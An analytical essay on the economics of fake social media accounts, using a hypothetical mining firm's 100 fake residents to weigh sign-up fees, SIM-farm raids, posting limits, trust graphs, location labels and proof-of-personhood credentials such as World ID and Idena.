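Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the email records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Between 0.6% and 1.6% of them sent more messages in a day than the limits allowed. When measured by the hour, the share rose to between 5% and 13%, because many people turned on their computers just long enough to send their email, while spammers' machines ran all night.

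A charge for each post would be even less effective against fake accounts. The mining firm's fake residents post five times a day, and so do many real people, so both would pay the same amount. The operator of the fake accounts could bill its client for the charge, while real people would have to cover it themselves.

### Charging for each account

A sign-up fee separates the two groups better. A genuine user pays once, while an operator pays again whenever the platform removes an account. If an account-day is worth *v* to the operator, the fee makes the account unprofitable when

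**fee > (*v* − *g* − share of *F*) × *D* − *a***

For the mining network, *a* is $2 and the other costs are $0.40 a day. The table gives the fee needed to deter each of two operators. One values an account-day at $1, and the other is a scammer who takes $1,000 from one victim every 200 account-days, or $5 per account-day.

| Survival time | Fee needed if an account-day is worth $1 | Fee needed if it is worth $5 |
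|---|---|---|
| 2 days | None (already unprofitable) | $7.20 |
| 20 days | $10 | $90 |
| 200 days | $118 | $918 |

If fakes last 20 days and a genuine user stays for five years, the operator pays the fee about 90 times as often as the user. This is a far better margin than Laurie and Clayton found for email. If fakes last 200 days, the operator pays only about nine times as often, and the fee needed to make fakes unprofitable is more than most people would pay to join a social network. A fee therefore works only on a platform that already removes fakes quickly, and it can't deter a state agency that doesn't need its accounts to be profitable.

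In October 2023, X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines about $1 a year to post, reply or like. Those who didn't pay could still read. X has not published how many fake accounts the fee prevented. The trial could not have shown much about how well a fee stops determined operators, because they could register their accounts in another country.

A worldwide $1 fee would probably hurt sellers of fake engagement most. In NATO StratCom's latest experiment, a €252 purchase used 30,011 accounts, so each earned less than one euro cent. An account would have to serve about 100 such orders to recover a dollar. The fee would have little effect on the mining firm. If each of its accounts survived ten days, the fee would add ten cents to the 60 cents the firm spends per account per day.

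Needing a way to pay can be a greater obstacle than the size of the fee. A platform can easily connect a hundred fake residents who pay with one bank card, so the firm would need many cards or a supplier of stolen ones. But genuine newcomers without a card could not join at all, and a dissident would have to trust the platform with a name she had good reason to hide. Anyone the platform removed by mistake might also have to pay again.

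With paid verification, a platform charges for status instead of for opening an account. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the blue badge, which it had previously given to accounts whose identity it had checked, for $8 a month. Impersonators bought badges almost immediately, and one posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. A card payment did not prove that the account's name was true, and part of the European Commission's later fine was based on this weakness.

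A fee of eight dollars a month is about 27 cents a day, which would raise the mining firm's cost per account-day by 44%. But X also ranks paying users' replies higher. If that increases an account's views by more than 44%, the firm pays less per view than before. The ranking also puts the fake accounts' replies above those of real residents who don't pay.

### Seizing the phone numbers

Another approach is to attack the businesses that supply fake accounts. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) describes online crime as increasingly dependent on specialists who sell services to one another. Buying these services saves criminals money but makes them depend on suppliers that the police can find.

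On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided one of these suppliers with support from the EU police agency Europol. The Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* lists 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that hold and run many SIM cards), 40,000 SIM cards and five servers among the items seized. The service offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries and had helped create about 50 million accounts. CyberScoop gives Europol's count as more than 49 million and reports that the US Secret Service had disrupted another large network around New York a month earlier.

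Fifty million accounts from 40,000 cards would average 1,250 per card, though the sellers had presumably used and discarded other cards before the raid. Known fraud losses of nearly €5 million come to about ten euro cents per account. Most of the accounts may never have been used for fraud, or their victims may not have been traced, since the loss figure covers mainly Latvia and Austria.

The raid's effect on prices is unclear because Dek and colleagues' published price data end in July 2025 and the police gave no prices. It is also unclear why SMS-Activate closed in December 2025 and whether it had a successor. Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026), marketing from a competitor, attributes the closure to a mix of payment, supply and regulatory problems and reports no credible evidence of a successor by May 2026. But Capterra's *HeroSMS Software Review 2026* (2026), a software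 directory entry, describes a service "built on SMS-Activate infrastructure". Neither is a strong source. Whether or not SMS-Activate had a successor, customers could buy the same product from another supplier within six months of the closure.

Older evidence shows that supply can recover quickly. Twitter's mass suspension of sellers' accounts had raised the cost of a working account tenfold, to about 40 cents. Two weeks later, only half of new purchases arrived already suspended, and the cost had fallen to 8 cents. Google's action against cheap internet phone numbers raised prices again, but it closed off a method that every seller could use, whereas a raid removes one seller and leaves the method available to the others.

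In April 2025 the UK government announced a ban on possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason. Verifying an account with a British number cost an average of 10 cents in the year to July 2025, a baseline for judging the ban's effect. Any price increase should be clearest for WhatsApp and Telegram, since operators on other platforms can switch to foreign numbers. Legitimate businesses that use similar equipment may have to justify it, and people who rent temporary numbers for privacy may pay more.

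Even a large increase in the price of verification would add little to the cost of an expensive persona. If the price rose from 10 cents to $1, the mining firm would pay 9 cents more per account per day, assuming each account still lasted ten days. The same increase could put a seller of likes out of business.

### Making new accounts worth less

A platform can also reduce what an operator gains from each account without charging a fee. The simplest way is to limit how often new accounts can post. Suppose accounts may post only once a day for their first 30 days. The mining firm's accounts last ten days, so the limit always applies to them. The firm now needs 500 accounts to publish what 100 did before, which raises its cost per post fivefold.

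The firm could avoid the limit by buying old accounts, like the 575,000 dormant ones Meta found in Pakistan. So the platform would have to count days of normal activity instead of days since registration, but cheap AI agents make normal activity easier to fake too. A genuine newcomer who sees an accident at the mine could describe it in only one post.

Ranking by earned trust lets people post but shows their posts to few others until they have built a good record. If new accounts get a tenth of the usual views, the price of each letter to the council in the earlier example rises from $600 to $6,000. The newcomer also loses nine-tenths of her audience. If she joined to oppose the mine's permit, the council may vote before many people see her objections.

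If any account's likes count towards trust, the firm's fake accounts can earn it by liking one another's posts. Graph-based defences try to prevent this by starting from accounts the platform knows to be genuine and measuring how well others are connected to them. They rely on the fact that one person can create any number of fake accounts and connect them to each other, but can't force real people to accept them as friends.

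Suppose each of the town's 5,000 adults has 20 connections and starts with one unit of trust. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its connections. The firm's 100 fakes start with none, and residents have accepted only ten connections with them in total. Each of those connections passes at most 0.05 units to the fakes per round. After five rounds, the fakes have at most 2.5 units in total, or an average of 0.025 each, while a typical resident still has about one. Adding another 100 fakes would halve that average unless residents connected with them too.

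A real newcomer with one friend would have about 0.05 units, only twice the highest possible average for fakes. Dividing each account's score by its number of connections would give her the same score as everyone else, but it would do the same for a fake whose only connection was a real resident. Someone who knows nobody on the platform would score zero either way.

The method works better on networks of real friends than on platforms where people follow strangers. Meme accounts like those in Meta's smaller Iranian network can gain thousands of followers who don't believe they know the owner. Operators can also mislead network-based detectors by changing whom their accounts follow, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

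Since November 2025, X profiles have displayed the country or region where X believes the account is based. Users quickly found popular accounts about American politics that were apparently run from other continents. A foreign label makes an account posing as American less useful to its operator, who must either accept the loss or pay for a convincing American connection. The Iranian operators Meta identified were already using only North American internet addresses on its services, so well-funded networks can probably get the label they want.

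When X introduced its location labels, it acknowledged that some were wrong. Travel, emigration and software that hides a user's location can make an honest account look suspicious, and even a correct label may endanger someone who criticises a government from inside the country. X lets users show a broader region instead, which protects them but makes the label less informative. In the mining town, a resident who joins the debate while working abroad might look like an impostor. The public relations firm's employee posts from an office in the capital, so all 100 accounts would get accurate domestic labels.

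## Can proof of personhood limit fake accounts?

One employee runs all 100 of the mining firm's fake residents. If the platform could limit each person to one account, it could block 99 of the fake accounts without reading their posts. Proof-of-personhood methods attempt this by asking for evidence that an account's owner is a real person who hasn't registered before.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a general design for such a system. A personhood credential is a digital proof, usually stored on a phone, that its holder is a real person. The issuer could be a government, a company or a non-profit organisation. The system has to meet two requirements:

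1. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Credentials also expire, or holders must confirm them from time to time, so that a stolen or sold one eventually stops working.
2. Nobody can link the different places where a person uses the credential. A platform learns only that someone holds a valid credential and, if it asks, whether they have already used it there. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and platforms can't match their users, even if they all share their records.

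The design relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. How well a model writes makes no difference. A resident who uses AI to translate her objections to the mine would pass the check. Accounts that only repost real people's messages would face the same limit as any others, even though they contain no AI-written text for a detector to find.

Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, the largest system of this kind. The paper discloses the connection and does not endorse World ID or any other system.

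### How a platform notices a second registration

The protocol that Adler and colleagues sketch has four steps:

1. The person shows the issuer some evidence, such as a passport. Their phone picks a long random number, the secret, and computes a second number from it, the public key. If the person hasn't enrolled before, the issuer adds the public key to a list. It never sees the secret.
2. When the person registers with a platform, the phone combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a pseudonym.
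3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the platform that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the sender knows a secret matching some key on the issuer's list, and that the pseudonym comes from that secret and this platform's name.
4. The platform checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym among those it has already accepted.

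In a simple kind of zero-knowledge proof, the checker sets a series of random challenges. Someone who doesn't know the secret has a 50% chance of passing each one, so the chance of passing 40 in a row is less than one in a trillion.

There are several ways to compute the pseudonym. In one of them, each platform's name determines a base number *b*, and everyone uses the same prime number *p*. For a person whose secret is *s*,

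**pseudonym = the remainder when *b*ˢ is divided by *p***

Suppose *p* is 23 and the mining firm's employee has the secret 6. The first platform's base is 5, and 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The employee registers the fictional resident Alice under pseudonym 8. When the employee tries to register Ben, the calculation gives 8 again, and the platform refuses. A different secret wouldn't work because it wouldn't match any key on the issuer's list.

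A second platform has the base 7, and 7⁶ leaves a remainder of 4. The employee can register there once too. If the platforms compare records, they find an 8 and a 4, and nothing shows that both belong to the same person. With numbers this small, anyone could try all 22 possible secrets, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

This separation protects a resident who criticises the mine on one platform and discusses her health on another. It also protects the employee, who can start again on the second platform after the first suspends Alice.

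### Who could issue the credentials

An issuer needs to tell whether a person has enrolled before, and the simplest way is to use existing identity documents. The issuer can record that someone has used a passport number without recording which credential they received. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that software can check, and this data is much harder to fake than a photograph of the document. British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

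The EU Digital Identity Wallet is an app for storing official credentials. Biometric Update reported that Ireland was on schedule to launch its version by the EU deadline, the end of 2026. To limit fake accounts, a wallet would have to give a platform the same pseudonym each time the same person registered. Letting people create new pseudonyms whenever they liked would protect their privacy, but the platform could not then use the pseudonyms to detect duplicate accounts.

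World ID verifies people by their bodies instead of their documents, using a device called an Orb that photographs their eyes and face. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company behind World ID as saying that the Orb turns the images into an "iris code", checks that the person has never enrolled, and sends the encrypted images to the person's phone. When the Orb launched in the United States, Weiss (2025) reported that people who enrol receive a cryptocurrency called WLD.

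A fourth method is vouching, in which existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems that use personal judgements of this kind. These systems need no documents or scanners, but a person who belongs to several separate social circles may be able to get a credential through each.

| Basis of the credential | How the issuer looks for duplicates | What a person needs to enrol | Coverage |
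|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Compares document numbers | A passport or similar document | Most people, but about 850 million have no official ID |
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Relies on national identity records | An app from an EU country | Europe only |
| Iris scan (World ID) | Compares iris codes | A visit to an Orb | About 17.9 million people in April 2026 |
| Vouching | Looks for odd patterns in who vouches for whom | Acquaintances who are already members | Small communities |

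The World ID figure of 17.9 million comes from Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The company announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, so the total roughly tripled in less than two years if both figures count the same thing. But 17.9 million is only about 0.2% of the world's population. If holders were spread evenly, a platform with ten million users would have about 22,000 of them.

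Companies have started to adopt World ID, though mostly for purposes other than limiting how many accounts each person has. In April 2026 Zoom planned to use it against impersonation on video calls, DocuSign was testing it for signatures, and Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States. Mahasenan (2026), in *World ID Expands With Tinder, Zoom Features*, also names Reddit and two games companies, and reports that applications will pay fees to use the system. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes tools launched for banks in October. Account limits matter most to services where strangers meet, such as Reddit and Tinder.

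Each company chooses the level of World ID verification it requires, according to Axios, so a check doesn't always involve an iris scan. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* lists two alternatives to the Orb, World's iris scanner: a quick check by phone and a proof of details such as age from a government document. A phone check may show that somebody is present, but it doesn't show whether that person has already opened many other accounts.

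### Renting people by the fortnight

An operator who can't forge a credential can pay somebody who has one. The best evidence on this comes from Idena, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that was meant to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. To keep an account, its owner had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, once every one to three weeks. All owners had to do this at the same time, so few people could maintain a second account.

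*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that bots did not get past the puzzles used by Idena, a proof-of-personhood network, between August 2019 and May 2022. Idena had also made accounts risky to buy. It locked away a fifth of each account's earnings, and the seller could destroy the account after the sale by withdrawing that money. Operators therefore paid people to keep solving the puzzles and held the keys to their accounts. One Russian operator claimed more than 500 participants, and an Indonesian one turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts.

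Twenty-three entities controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022, and three of them controlled about 19%. Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred this control from accounts that acted at the same moment and sent their earnings to the same place. Some participants may have willingly let someone else manage their accounts, but a platform meant to have one account per person has the same problem either way. The study is more credible because its findings were awkward for its authors, one of whom founded Idena and two of whom hold its currency.

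An Idena account typically earned $14 per round, but nobody knows how much of that went to the person solving the puzzles. If operators paid the median Russian wage of $2.18 an hour for half an hour of work every two weeks, each person cost about 8 cents a day. Idena's rewards covered that cost, whereas an operator on a social media platform would need another source of money.

### Prices for verified identities

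People have sold World IDs too. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed reports that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris data from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The company behind World ID replied that people were trading verified IDs, not iris scans. It told The Block that people had received incentives to sign up and have the ID sent to a stranger's app. It then changed the in-person sign-up process and the codes that link a scan to a phone.

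In April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale at a much lower price, starting at 50 cents (Traders Union, *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*). *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) covers the reaction. An advertisement does not prove that the accounts worked or that their owners had visited an Orb, so the two prices are poor evidence that World IDs became cheaper.

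An undated essay, *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, guesses that bribing people to enrol would cost $20 to $100 per credential across several systems. It estimates that renting an Idena participant costs about $20 a month, eight times the figure based on Russian wages.

Identity checks that rely on uploaded images are a weaker barrier. Payments Industry Intelligence's *The dark web's discount identity market for bank biometrics* reports that a stolen ID scan with a matching selfie costs as little as $30, and that software can imitate a live camera. Ready-made accounts may be even cheaper. According to DomainTools, the Chinese-language wholesaler that offers identity-checked TikTok accounts quoted about $3.20 per account in August 2026, though not specifically for the checked ones. Another shop sold new X accounts for $9 and old ones for $20, with no mention of an identity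 check, so buyers can pay as much for an account's age as for its owner's identity.

### What a credential adds to an account-day

If a credential costs *R* to buy and supports *k* accounts on one platform, the earlier formula becomes

**cost per account-day = (*a* + *R*/*k*)/*D* + *g* + a share of *F***

For a rented credential, the daily rent divided by *k* replaces the *R* term. The mining firm currently pays 60 cents per account-day, and its accounts last ten days. The table shows its new cost if each account needs a credential and the platform removes accounts one at a time.

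| Price of a credential | One account per credential | Three accounts | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought for $0.50 | $0.65 | $0.62 | $0.61 |
| Rented for $20 a month | $1.27 | $0.82 | $0.67 |
| Bought for $30 | $3.60 | $1.60 | $0.90 |
| Bought for $100 | $10.60 | $3.93 | $1.60 |

A credential that costs an operator 50 cents is no more of an obstacle than phone verification. If it costs $30, a limit of one account per credential makes the network six times as expensive. That would deter an operator who values an account-day at $1, but not the scammer who earns $5 per account-day. Unlike a sign-up fee of the same size, the credential costs honest users nothing.

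Allowing three accounts per credential instead of one cuts the credential cost per account to a third, but the platform can prevent this saving by suspending all three accounts when it finds one. If each account alone would last ten days on average, three accounts suspended together would last only about three and a third days, so the credential would still provide ten account-days. At $30 per credential, the firm would then pay $4.00 per account-day with three accounts, compared with $3.60 with one.

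However, the platform can suspend accounts together only if it knows that they belong to the same person. Adler and colleagues suggest that a person's permitted accounts could be unlinkable even on a single platform. A phone could include a number from 1 to *k* when it calculates each pseudonym, and prove that the number is in range without revealing it. A teacher could then keep her professional account separate from one about her illness, but the mining firm would also get the prices in the table.

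An operator can also use the same credential on several platforms. A $30 credential used on ten platforms adds 30 cents per account-day instead of $3. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* argues more generally that each new service that accepts a credential makes an extra one more valuable to an attacker, while the cost of bribing someone stays the same. The claim about bribery is doubtful, since people who need their only credential for their own accounts will probably charge more to part with it.

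The number of people required may deter operators more than the price. To keep 100 fake residents active for 60 days, the firm needs 600 accounts in total. A platform can permanently refuse a pseudonym it has suspended, so with a limit of one account per credential, the firm would need 600 different people, any of whom might talk to a journalist. With a limit of three, it would need 200. If the platform accepted only credentials from a local issuer that checks residence, 600 people would be 12% of the town's adults, and the firm could hardly recruit them in secret.

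### Exclusion and the power of issuers

A compulsory credential would shut out people who can't get one. If 2% of the ten million genuine users on the mine's chosen platform had no acceptable document and lived far from an Orb, 200,000 of them would lose their accounts. If 1% of accounts are fake, that is twice the number of fakes. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that people who can't get a credential from one can try another. This also lets an operator collect a credential from each issuer. With three issuers and three accounts per credential, one person could hold nine accounts.

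The strongest reason to want several issuers is the power a single issuer would have. A government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a company could decide which services may use its system. An essay in Noema calls proof of personhood "constitutional infrastructure" because it will help determine who can speak and trade online. World's iris scans carry a further risk, because people can't replace their irises if the scan data leaks. Several governments have restricted the company's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions.

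State influence operations are harder to limit with proof of personhood, because the government that runs the fake accounts may also issue the credentials. It could add any number of invented citizens to its list, and the cryptography would confirm that each was on it. A platform could refuse that government's credentials, but then its real citizens would lose a way to prove they are real people. A private issuer with weak controls could also issue credentials to invented people. The main safeguard Adler and colleagues propose is outside audits.

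### Anonymity, coercion and lost credentials

The protocol hides which credential a person used, but a platform can still recognise people by their browser, internet address or writing. Timing can also reveal who they are, for example if only one person enrols on a given morning and a new pseudonym appears a minute later. A resident who fears the mining company has to trust a system she probably can't check. If she doesn't trust it, she may stop posting, even if the mathematics is sound. But the alternative may be worse for her, since platforms that can't tell people from AI agents might demand her passport.

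People may also hand over their credentials under pressure. One Egyptian operator on Idena shared images of children taking part, and Ohlhaver and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had paid the children or they thought it was a game. An employer could also demand its staff's credentials. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests asking applicants in a live interview whether they are under pressure, followed by another check a few days later. These steps would make renting people more expensive, but honest applicants would have to go through them too.

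Letting people take back a credential they have sold is a more promising defence. A World ID holder can do this with a second scan at an Orb, which also helps someone who has lost a phone. If a third of sellers reclaimed their IDs immediately, buyers would pay one and a half times as much for each ID that kept working. The version of World ID released in April 2026 replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that users can recover, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

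But replacing lost credentials can undermine the limit on accounts. If the new credential has a new secret, it produces new pseudonyms, and a platform can't tell that the person has registered before. Someone could sell a credential, get a replacement and sell that too, and a suspended user could use a replacement to return. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that making replacement too easy weakens the limit. They suggest short expiry dates instead, so that a person who loses a credential only has to wait for the next renewal.

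Another solution is to derive the pseudonym from something permanent, such as a passport number, so that it survives a lost phone. But there are so few passport numbers that whoever computes the pseudonyms could try them all and identify every user. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* describes a system for existing online accounts that splits the calculation among several servers so that no single server can do this. Users would then have to trust the servers' owners not to collude.

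### Real people with AI agents

A credential shows that a person registered an account, but not that a person writes the posts. Its holder can let an AI agent post all day. Adler and colleagues accept this but argue that the limit on accounts still reduces the harm, because one automated account is much less useful to an operator than a thousand. They also propose letting people vouch for their agents with their own credentials, so that a platform could suspend the person if the agent misbehaved. In October 2026, World outlined a similar idea and named OpenAI's personal agents as an example, though EconoTimes notes that World announced no partnership.

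The mining firm could therefore pay 100 real residents to let its agents post under their names. The accounts would not be synthetic, because they would belong to real people with valid credentials, but other residents would still be misled about who was behind the campaign. Requiring credentials would still force the firm to find 100 willing residents, and unlike fictional supporters, any of them could regret the arrangement and reveal it.

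### Credentials as an option

Most of these objections are weaker if the credential is optional, but an optional credential is also less effective. Adler and colleagues apply an argument from economics to AI agents whose owners can choose whether to verify them. If trustworthy owners can easily prove they are trustworthy, they will, and people will start to distrust those who don't.

Proof of personhood can limit fake social media accounts only once nearly everyone has a credential. Suppose 1% of a platform's accounts are fake and none of them has a credential. If 0.2% of genuine users are verified, which is roughly World ID's share of the world's population, 1% of unverified accounts are still fake. That share rises to 2% if half of genuine users are verified, and to 9% if 90% are. Even when 99% of genuine users are verified, about half of the unverified accounts belong to real people.

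A verified badge can also help an operator who buys a credential, because readers will trust the account more. At 50 cents per credential, the mining firm would probably buy badges for all 100 residents. At $30 each, it might buy them only for its best personas and use the unverified accounts for likes.

Optional credentials are more useful where a platform has to count people. An online poll about the mine could accept one vote per credential while leaving the discussion open to everyone. The poll would leave out residents without credentials, but the employee would have to recruit other people to cast more than one vote.

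A platform could also use credentials to exempt genuine newcomers from the posting limits and low ranking it imposes on new accounts. The firm's fake residents could escape these restrictions too, but each would need a credential from a different person.
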